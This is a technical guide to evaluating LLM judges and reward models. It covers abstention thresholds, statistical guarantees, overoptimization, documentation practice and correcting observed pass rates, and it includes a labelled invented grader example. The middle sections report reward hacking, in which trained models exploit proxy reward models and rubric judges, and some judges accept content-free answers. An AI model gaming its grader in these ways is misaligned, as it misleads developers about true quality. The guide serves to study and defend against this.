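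Unreadable output is often easy to fix. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's free-text verdicts were unreadable, compared with almost none of another's. Once the researchers forced the replies into a fixed format, at least 99.8% of every judge's verdicts were valid. But *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that some judges gave replies that had the right format but contained no verdict.

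Misread output is harder to notice than missing output because the record looks complete. The code in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) searched for the word "CORRECT", which is also part of "INCORRECT", so it recorded every "INCORRECT" verdict as "CORRECT". The researchers caught the mistake because a very small model appeared to score 100% on a trivia test.

Programmed checkers have similar trouble extracting answers from text. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), extraction failed on MMLU-Pro for 47.4% of answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but for only 6.0% of answers from the 70-billion-parameter version. Counting these failures as wrong answers would exaggerate the difference in knowledge between the two models.

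### Coverage and error

Two numbers describe a grader that abstains:

coverage = (accepted verdicts) / (all cases)

error among accepted verdicts = (wrong accepted verdicts) / (accepted verdicts)

Suppose a grader judges 1,000 cases and is right on 800, an error of 20%. The user sorts the verdicts by confidence and accepts only the top 600, of which 570 are right. The error falls to 30/600, or 5%, at 60% coverage. Repeating this with other cut-offs gives a curve:

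| Verdicts accepted | Right | Coverage | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 294 | 30% | 2% |
| 600 | 570 | 60% | 5% |
| 800 | 700 | 80% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 100% | 20% |

The curve of error against coverage depends on how well the confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones, so temperature scaling can't improve it. If the confidence were random, the error would stay near 20% at any coverage.

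The 400 withheld cases include 170 of the grader's 200 mistakes, which leaves 30 among the accepted verdicts. If people review the withheld cases and get 10% wrong, they add 40 errors, so the final results contain 70 errors, or 7%. A user who quotes the 5% error rate should therefore add that it covers only the accepted verdicts.

Abstaining on more cases doesn't always help. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) used a panel of LLM votes to predict the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Cohen's kappa between the predictions and the actual results was 0.14 for all cases, 0.29 for the 49% with clear majorities, and 0.27 for the 25% with unanimous votes. The estimates are too uncertain to show that requiring unanimity was worse, but the extra abstentions brought no visible benefit.

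### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced a way to choose a cut-off with a statistical guarantee. A cut-off chosen simply because it gave 5% error on some labelled cases might give a higher error on new cases.

The method starts with a measure of confidence called simulated annotators. The judge's prompt contains a few comparisons, typically five, with one real annotator's choices, and the judge predicts that annotator's choice in the new case. It does the same with examples from four other annotators. If the five predicted probabilities for answer A are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the judge chooses A with a confidence of 0.70, their average.

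With GPT-4-turbo judging summaries, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.196 to 0.039. Examples with random labels also reduced it, to 0.079, so about three quarters of the improvement did not depend on real people's choices.

Next, the user needs a calibration set of human-labeled cases. The main tests used 500. The method starts at the strictest threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, then calculates an upper confidence limit on the true error rate. It stops before this limit exceeds the user's target. If 30 of 600 accepted verdicts are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the 90% upper limit is about 6.3%. A 10% target would allow at most 50 errors in 600 accepted verdicts.

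The guarantee has two parts:

P(error among accepted verdicts ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Here α is the error target and δ is the risk of missing it. If both are 0.1, at least 90% of the calibration sets the user could have drawn lead to a threshold with a true error of 10% or less. The user can't tell whether their own set is one of these. The formula also sets no minimum coverage, so a grader that abstained on everything would satisfy it.

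To save money, Jung and colleagues arrange three judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B, the cheapest, judges every case. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4-turbo if GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is below its threshold too, the cascade abstains. Each judge gets a third of the allowed δ and its own threshold, which is set on the calibration cases that the earlier judges left undecided. The cascade's overall error is a weighted average of the three judges' errors, so it can't exceed the target if all three meet it.

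The table shows results on summaries with a target of 90% agreement with people, over 1,000 random splits into calibration and test cases.

| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, all verdicts | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, observed calibration error below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with guarantee | 55.7% | 90.8% |

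The last two methods have similar coverage, but the one that makes no allowance for chance misses the target more than half the time.

On chatbot answers, with an 85% target, the cascade covered 63.2% of cases, and GPT-4-turbo judged only 17.5% of those. With five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as calling GPT-4-turbo once for every case. Using one simulated annotator instead brought the cost to about a third less than those single calls and still covered 60.9% of cases.

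### SCOPE

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) needs only two calls per case and accepts more verdicts, but its guarantee is weaker. The judge sees the two answers in both orders. Let p₁ be the probability that it prefers answer X when X comes first, and p₂ the probability when X comes second. The method averages them and calculates the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

p = (p₁ + p₂)/2

uncertainty = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

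If the judge gives X a probability of 0.95 in both orders, the average p is 0.95 and the uncertainty is 0.20. If it gives X 0.95 in first place but only 0.15 in second, p is 0.55 and the uncertainty is 0.688, just below the maximum of 0.693. Verdicts that depend on position therefore tend to be withheld. This benefit comes from averaging the two orders, not from the entropy formula, which ranks cases the same way as the closeness of p to 0.5.

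The user then chooses an acceptable error rate α, which works like a budget. On the calibration set, each right verdict adds α to the budget and each wrong one takes away 1 − α. The method accepts as many verdicts as it can while keeping at least 1 in the budget, which is the same as requiring:

wrong accepted verdicts ≤ α × (accepted verdicts) − 1

With α = 0.10, this rule tolerates 59 errors in 600 accepted verdicts, compared with 50 under the rule in *Trust or Escalate*.

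Badshah and colleagues tested four open models on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks. At a 10% target, the average error was between 9.7% and 9.9%, with the following coverage:

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

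A stricter target is expensive. At 5%, Llama-3.1-70B covered only 7.2% of MT-Bench.

Badshah and colleagues report that the method from Jung and colleagues' *Trust or Escalate* covered only 17% to 23% of MT-Bench with the same judges. However, Badshah and colleagues' version of the method used majority votes among five simulated annotators, which allow only three levels of confidence, while the original averages probabilities. The two methods being compared also offer guarantees of different strength.

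The guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over all possible calibration sets. With a specialized judge from Skywork, the error on MT-Bench averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the results were spread roughly evenly around the average, nearly half the splits had a measured error above 10%, although some of that spread comes from chance in the test cases. A user who calibrates once may prefer the method that meets its target nine times out of ten.

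The proof also has a gap, because it treats a new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases even though the threshold was fitted only to the latter. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that a similar rule needs an extra allowance, which is larger if removing one case can move the threshold far. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, use the same kind of budget and claim only that the error approaches the target as the calibration set grows. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that such an allowance can't be removed in general. The practical effect seems small here, since the average error stayed at or below 10% even with 50 calibration cases.

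### Where the guarantees stop

Both guarantees cover a whole collection of cases, so the error can be much higher in part of it. Suppose the 1,000 cases in the earlier example come from two domains:

| Domain | Cases | Accepted | Wrong | Coverage | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 600 | 500 | 10 | 83% | 2% |
| Maths | 400 | 100 | 20 | 25% | 20% |
| Both | 1,000 | 600 | 30 | 60% | 5% |

The grader meets a 10% error target overall, but one in five of its accepted maths verdicts is wrong. A maths teacher needs a separate threshold, set using maths cases.

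The guarantees also assume that new cases resemble the calibration set. When Badshah and colleagues set Qwen2.5-32B's threshold on RewardBench and used it on Chatbot Arena, the judge accepted 97.7% of the pairs and its error was 20.3%, twice the target. When they set the threshold on Chatbot Arena and used it on RewardBench, the error was 3.8%, but the share of pairs the judge accepted fell from 98.3% to 71.3%.

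Smaller changes may do less damage. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one set of chatbots and tested it on answers from others. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of splits, though coverage at the 85% target fell to 55.4%. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested decision models built on two LLMs in nine changed environments, with a 10% error target. With a simple uncertainty threshold, their errors averaged 6.4% and 4.8%, but they missed the target in 5 and 3 of 27 tests respectively. An average across several new domains can therefore hide failures in some of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that even a change in the share of good answers can alter the chance that a verdict is right.

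Ties are another gap, because Badshah and colleagues left out every pair that people had called a tie, and a user can't do that without asking people first. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of pairs with a clear preference, and people would call 10% of the accepted pairs ties. If every preference on a tied pair counts as wrong, the error across all accepted pairs is 0.9 × 10% + 10% = 19%. A stricter instruction about ties might prevent some of these errors, but it could also hide real differences.

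Mistakes in the human labels also affect the abstention threshold. In SCOPE, randomly flipping 5% of the calibration labels reduced Llama-3.1-70B's coverage of MT-Bench from 54.8% to 14.7%. The error stayed below the target because the flipped labels looked like mistakes by the judge and made the threshold stricter. Mistakes that people share with the judge, such as those caused by a preference for long answers, would make the threshold too lenient because wrong verdicts would look right.

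### What happens to withheld cases

People may also struggle with the cases on which a grader abstains. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgements on each of 600 chatbot comparisons. On average, 90.2% of people chose the majority answer in cases the cascade judged, and 81.5% did in cases where it abstained. A single reviewer would disagree with the majority on almost one in five of these abstentions, so important ones may need several reviewers.

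Giving a judge more information can reduce the number of cases that need a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let a judge search the web when it was unsure whether a factual answer was correct. At a 20% error target, this raised the coverage of a Qwen3-8B judge from 7% to 82% on one set of questions. In the main results, another LLM that saw the reference answers supplied the labels, so the error rate measures disagreement with that LLM. The paper proposes human review for cases that remain uncertain, but the study excluded them instead.

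Excluding cases where the grader abstains can bias a comparison. Suppose a company compares its new chatbot with the old one on 1,000 pairs of responses. The grader judges the 600 clear cases and abstains on the rest, and the new chatbot wins 360 of the 600, or 60%. If people would split the other 400 evenly, the true win rate is 560 out of 1,000, or 56%.

Abstention can also widen gaps between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested classifiers on five datasets. On one, which involved deciding how two sentences are logically related, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group, but from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. On another, which involved recognizing hair colour in photos, accuracy for the worst group fell as the classifier abstained more, because its most confident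 predictions on that group were more often wrong than its less confident ones.

These were ordinary classifiers, but a grader that relies on a shortcut could fail in the same way. If it treats length as a sign of quality, for example, it may confidently reject correct short answers, and a higher confidence threshold won't catch those mistakes. When Jones and colleagues used models trained to be similarly accurate across groups, abstention improved accuracy for every group. Makers should check accuracy by group before they add an abstention rule.

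### What the documentation should report

The entry on abstention should state the rule for abstaining, including the measure of confidence and the exact threshold. If the maker promises an error rate, the entry should say whether the promise holds on average or with a stated probability. It should also describe the calibration cases, including their number, their source and whether they included ties. A new version of the grader needs a new threshold because its confidence scores may have changed.

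Makers should report coverage and error by domain in a table, like the one for chat and maths, with the number of cases behind each figure. Results at several thresholds let users choose a balance between errors and human work. Makers should also list ties, abstentions, refusals and unreadable replies separately and state how each affects the reported accuracy.

The entry should record where withheld cases go and how reliable the next step is. For the grader in the example, it might read: "Verdicts with a confidence below 0.85 go to two teachers, who decide together. In our test, this was 17% of chat cases and 75% of maths cases." A school that mainly grades maths could then see that its teachers would still have to grade most cases.

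## Reward models used as training targets

A reward model can pass all the tests described so far and still fail once another model trains against its score, because training changes the answers the reward model has to judge. Suppose it judges ordinary answers correctly but overrates one kind of bad answer, which makes up 1% of a chatbot's output. A test on that output would hardly reveal the fault. If each round of training doubles the odds of such answers, they will make up 56% of the output after seven rounds.

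*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias part of a reward model's score comes from systematic preferences, such as scoring long or flattering answers higher. Reward hacking occurs when training raises this part of the score instead of the part that reflects quality.

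Noise alone makes the score overstate quality but doesn't make the answers worse. If true quality has a variance of 4 and independent, normally distributed noise has a variance of 1, then 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of any gain in score is a real gain in quality. For quality to fall while the score rises, there must be another source of error. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, so it learns to reward length. Training against the reward model then produces answers longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps.

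### True and proxy reward in the 2022 experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect, which they call overoptimization. Having people judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and defined its score as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

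They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. For both methods, they measured the distance from the starting model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average over the new answers of ln(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

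KL is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9. With d as the square root of KL, the gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The gold reward rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 and the gain returns to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for n up to 60,000.

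Larger proxies had a smaller β, so gold reward fell less as optimization continued. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a maker who reports that a reward model is safe "up to a KL of 10" has to name the optimization method. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL.

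Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty acted like stopping training early, because it did not change the gold reward at a given distance from the starting model. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues also calculated the benefit of collecting fresh labels and training a new proxy partway through. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, each with a new proxy, the gold reward increases by β × d × ln k. The gold reward at the peak of the reinforcement learning curve is β × d, so one new proxy halfway there would increase it by about 69% (ln 2 ≈ 0.69). This assumes that α and β stay the same for each new proxy, which they did not test.

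The experiments use the gold reward model in place of human labelers, who can prefer an answer that only looks right. Training can exploit labelers' mistakes as well as the proxy's. The experiments leave this out, so they may understate the problem.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

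Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one:

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once KL exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise the limit. Collecting ten times as many comparisons increases the useful distance by only about 2.3.

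In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, NVIDIA's 70B reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the results closely fitted the predicted relationship. The experiments tested best-of-n sampling and a related method, but not reinforcement learning. Nobody knows p for a real reward model, so a user can't use the formula to calculate a safe distance. The formula does show why a maker should publish the number of comparisons.

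### Rubrics and LLM judges as rewards

Many developers now train against rubrics. An LLM judge checks an answer against a list of criteria for that prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. This makes the reward easier to inspect, but the score can still diverge from the quality of the answers.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate medical test. The score given by Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score given by GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for the model fell more than 21 points from its peak.

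The stronger judge's scores fell as the other judge's rose. Harsher grading alone would not explain this, because it would lower the scores throughout. The stronger judge's errors could still have changed as the answers changed, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers, which had become more uniform and template-like.

Leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no criterion earned a reward every time, reduced the decline. On science questions, the decline was 16.4 points instead of 21.5 when about half the criteria were left out. The peak barely changed, so developers who use this method still need to know when to stop training.

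*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares a weak and a strong training judge. At regular checkpoints, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last one and calculated the share that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
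|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

In the last two columns, agreement covers all criteria, while the rejection rate covers only new credits. Even so, a user who saw only the 82.9% would not expect most of the later medical credits to be wrong. Most of the judges' mistakes were ordinary, such as accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. Training made these mistakes more frequent but hardly changed the mix of types.

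A stronger judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% covered errors or unwanted content.

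Models made all of these judgements. Mahmoud and colleagues had checked the panel against human experts on individual criteria, but that check doesn't show that people would also prefer the original model's answers overall. They ran each configuration only once.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) notes earlier findings that using several reward models together reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

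### Does benchmark accuracy predict training results?

A reward model's accuracy can be a good predictor of how well it works for best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the chosen answers. This method doesn't change the starting model, and picking from 16 answers gives a KL divergence of only about 1.8, so the chosen answers remain fairly typical of that model.

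The relationship between benchmark scores and results was much weaker when Malik and colleagues trained a language model against 17 of the reward models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Very low scores predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Results dropped sharply if the reward model came from a different line of models than the one being trained, or had learned from different prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. The researchers advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the top-ranked one.

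*Personalized RewardBench* reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its own scores and PPO results, and lower correlations for two other benchmarks. These values appear to come from six reward models, too few to distinguish 0.37 from zero.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model against two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the other model's performance collapsed.

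Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the reward models' written explanations. A reward model might correctly prefer a sympathetic answer, but its explanation might cite the answer's bullet points. A language model trained with that reward model could then learn to add bullet points. On one benchmark, RRM-32B's explanations were unsound for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

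Across all seven reward models used for training, accuracy correlated with training results at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of verdicts that were both correct and soundly reasoned correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. With so few reward models, the one that failed has a large influence on these figures. Recalculating the correlations from the published results without it gives 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Accuracy was thus a fair guide to training results among the six reward models that worked, but it did not predict the seventh's failure.

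Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all of the starting model's answers, even if it ranks them perfectly. The same reward model can give widely spread scores to one language model's answers and nearly identical scores to another's, so the best reward model depends on which language model is being trained.

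Results also depend on which test is used after training. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B against five existing reward models. All five runs raised its score on AlpacaEval, but four lowered its score on Arena-Hard, another test of chat answers. The paper introduces a competing reward model, so its choice of settings may not have favored the others. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better Arena-Hard score. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make answers longer, while the 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

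Even a real improvement after training doesn't prove that a grader works. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model may have already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model could complete only 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about the cause. A maker who offers training gains as evidence that a grader works should therefore include a run with random rewards, more than one family of models, and a test newer than the models.

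### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a form of documentation for systems that keep learning from feedback. It gave three reasons why publishing a new model card after each update would not be enough. First, the effects of a deployed system change over time, and an update can undo earlier work to prevent harm. Second, model cards don't record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it, or what evidence would prove them wrong. Third, a model can change while its interface looks the same to users.

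A Reward Report has six sections:

| Section | Main contents |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, the dates when the reward is in use, and a contact |
| Optimization intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, other measures to watch, and known cases of reward hacking |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, and how they can challenge a decision |
| Implementation | How the designers built the reward, the algorithm, the data and its limitations |
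| Evaluation | Tests before and after deployment, and how far their results apply |
| System maintenance | When to review the report, which events require an earlier review, and a change log |

Gilbert and colleagues call the change log the key difference between their reports and other documentation. It records each update, the reason for it and what the developers have learned since the previous report. For example, a reader can learn from the log that a team changed its reward because users were gaming it, whereas a new model card might list only the new reward.

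"Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning" uses as its main example BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and designed to improve through user feedback. Meta had already published model cards. The Reward Report adds questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public use. The project also offers a template for other developers.

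The format suits a company that runs the whole system. The maker of a downloadable reward model usually doesn't know who will train against it or who will use the result. The template also has no specific entry for how a model's true quality changes as training moves it further from the starting model. But a grader's maker could adopt the change log and the list of events that require a review. Lambert and colleagues warn that abilities can appear and disappear as developers repeatedly train a model on feedback, and such changes are hard to trace without a log.

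### What a maker could record about training

The first entry should describe the training pressure that the maker tested. It should give the starting model, the algorithm, the number of steps, the highest KL divergence reached and the increase in the grader's score, and include a curve comparing that score with an independent measure of quality. The starting model matters because, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a model can't learn to exploit a grader with a kind of answer it never produces. A test with a weak model could therefore make a grader look safer than it is.

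The maker should also describe the answers the grader scored in those tests, both at the start of training and at later checkpoints. Useful details include their length, format, language and variety. If a user's model starts writing answers twice as long as any in the tests, the user then knows that the published results no longer apply, just as they wouldn't apply to a new domain.

Fresh human labels are the best evidence that the answers are really improving. People can compare answers from the current checkpoint and an earlier one without knowing which is which. Estimating the win rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 comparisons. A developer could run a stronger judge every few steps and save human comparisons for a few important checkpoints.

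Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no other judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it was not useful for deciding when to stop. However, the gap can't detect faults in the rubric, because it uses the rubric as the goal.

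Makers should also test inputs that contain no answer, such as empty text or an introduction with nothing after it. These inputs can be rare in ordinary tests but become common after training if the grader rewards them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that some judges accepted answers without content up to 80% of the time, even when they had a correct answer for comparison. The maker can publish the acceptance rate for each type of input without listing the exact texts.

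Finally, the documentation could include an expiry condition, which states when the maker's tests no longer support further training against the grader. A fixed number of steps would be a poor condition. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, quality peaked around step 240 on medical questions and around step 200 on science questions, and a different learning rate would probably move both peaks. It would be better to stop when any of these happens:

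- The KL or the grader's score goes beyond the tested range for the same algorithm.
- The answers become longer or more uniform than those in the maker's tests.
- An independent measure of quality falls clearly below its best value while the grader's score keeps rising.
- The developer changes the starting model, the prompts or the grader's version.

The third condition needs a margin for chance, since frequent checks cause false alarms, as they do with an anchor set. If quality is flat and each measurement has independent random error, three measurements in a row will decline steadily one time in six. The drop should therefore exceed the measurement uncertainty. The developer should also keep the earlier checkpoints so that it can return to the best one.

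The developer can update an expired grader instead of discarding it. This involves collecting human labels on the model's latest answers, retraining the grader on them and repeating the tests. The result is a new version, with its own tested range and a new entry in the change log.

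## Deciding whether to trust a score

A grader can be good enough for one decision and not for another, so a user has to read its documentation with a particular decision in mind. The page below documents a pass/fail grader that the tutoring company might use to check its chatbot's answers. The grader, its maker and all its results are invented.

### A completed example

**TutorCheck 2.1: grader documentation (INVENTED EXAMPLE)**

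| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Identity | LLM judge that returns pass or fail and a stated confidence. Runs on a dated version of a hosted model, which the provider will withdraw on 1 September 2027. The download contains the prompt, settings and parsing code. |
| Purpose | Decides whether a chatbot's answer to a pupil aged 11 to 16 is correct and clear enough to send unedited. Not for marking pupils' own work. |
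| Test cases | 400 maths answers and 200 pieces of writing feedback, in English, 50 to 400 words long, by chatbots A, B and C. We chose equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable answers. |
| Reference labels | Two teachers judged each answer and agreed on 88%. A third settled the rest. |
| Errors, maths | Passed 180 of 200 acceptable answers (sensitivity 0.90). Failed 140 of 200 unacceptable answers (specificity 0.70). |
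| Errors, writing feedback | Passed 85 of 100 acceptable answers (0.85). Failed 55 of 100 unacceptable answers (0.55). |
| Errors by chatbot, maths | Failed 53 of 70 unacceptable answers by A, 51 of 70 by B and 36 of 60 by C. Sensitivity was about 0.90 for all three. |
| Confidence, maths | Confidence of 0.9 or more: 126 of 140 passes and 96 of 100 fails were right. Below 0.9: 54 of 100 passes and 44 of 60 fails were right. |
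| Abstention | The grader always gives a verdict. We advise sending maths verdicts below 0.9 to a teacher, which leaves 60% coverage and a 7.5% error rate. |
| Empty answers | Passed 0 of 60. |
| Last anchor check | 1 November 2026: 2 of 100 verdicts had changed. |
| Training | We trained one 8-billion-parameter chatbot against the maths verdicts. At steps 0, 150 and 300, the grader passed 60%, 71% and 82% of its answers, and teachers passed 50%, 62% and 55%. Sensitivity was 0.90, 0.90 and 0.92, and specificity 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. Do not train beyond step 150. |

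### Accepting one verdict

Suppose the grader passes a maths answer and the company wants to send it to a pupil without a teacher reading it. The sensitivity of 0.90 doesn't show how likely this pass is to be right. That is the share of passed answers that are acceptable, and it depends on how good the chatbot is. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the formula:

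share of passes that are right = (sensitivity × r) / (sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r))

Here r is the share of all the chatbot's answers that are acceptable. The same reasoning works for fails and for verdicts with high confidence:

| Acceptable answers (r) | Passes that are right | Passes at 0.9+ confidence that are right | Fails that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 69% | 97% |
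| 50% | 75% | 90% | 88% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 44% |

In the documentation, 126 of the grader's 140 passes are correct, but that rate applies only to a chatbot whose answers are acceptable half the time, because the maker built the test set with that proportion. Most of the grader's passes are wrong when the chatbot is weak, and most of its fails are wrong when the chatbot is very good.

The effect is also large in real tests. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) describes a judge that looked for safety violations in a set where 8.3% of responses contained one. The judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, but only 32% of the responses it flagged contained violations.

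To accept a single verdict, the company needs the entries on purpose, test cases, errors and confidence, plus its own estimate of r. It should send the answer to a teacher if the question is outside the tested domain, the confidence is below 0.9, or the recalculated probability is too low for the purpose. If it wants 95% of unread answers to be acceptable and r is 50%, even a high-confidence pass doesn't meet that target.

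### Reporting a system's average

Now suppose the company runs the grader on 1,000 of its chatbot's maths answers and 600 pass. Reporting that 60% are acceptable would probably be wrong, because the grader's two kinds of error don't cancel out. If 500 of the answers are acceptable, the grader passes 450 of them and 150 of the 500 unacceptable ones, for a total of 600.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, reverses this calculation with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

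true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the company, this gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30/0.60 = 0.50.

The size and direction of the error depend on the true rate:

| True pass rate | Wrong passes per 100 answers | Wrong fails per 100 answers | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 | 3 | 48% |
| 50% | 15 | 5 | 60% |
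| 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 75% |
| 90% | 3 | 9 | 84% |

The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 75%, because wrong passes then outnumber wrong fails, and too low when the true rate is above 75%. If the company improved its chatbot's true rate from 50% to 90%, the observed rate would rise by only 24 points instead of 40.

The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes acceptable and unacceptable answers at the same rate. A one-point error in the observed rate becomes a 1.7-point error in the corrected rate when J is 0.6, and a five-point error when J is 0.2.

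### The confidence interval and the labelling effort

The corrected rate is uncertain because the company graded only a sample of its chatbot's answers, and because the maker estimated the sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels. The interval from Lee and colleagues includes all of this. Leaving out some small adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

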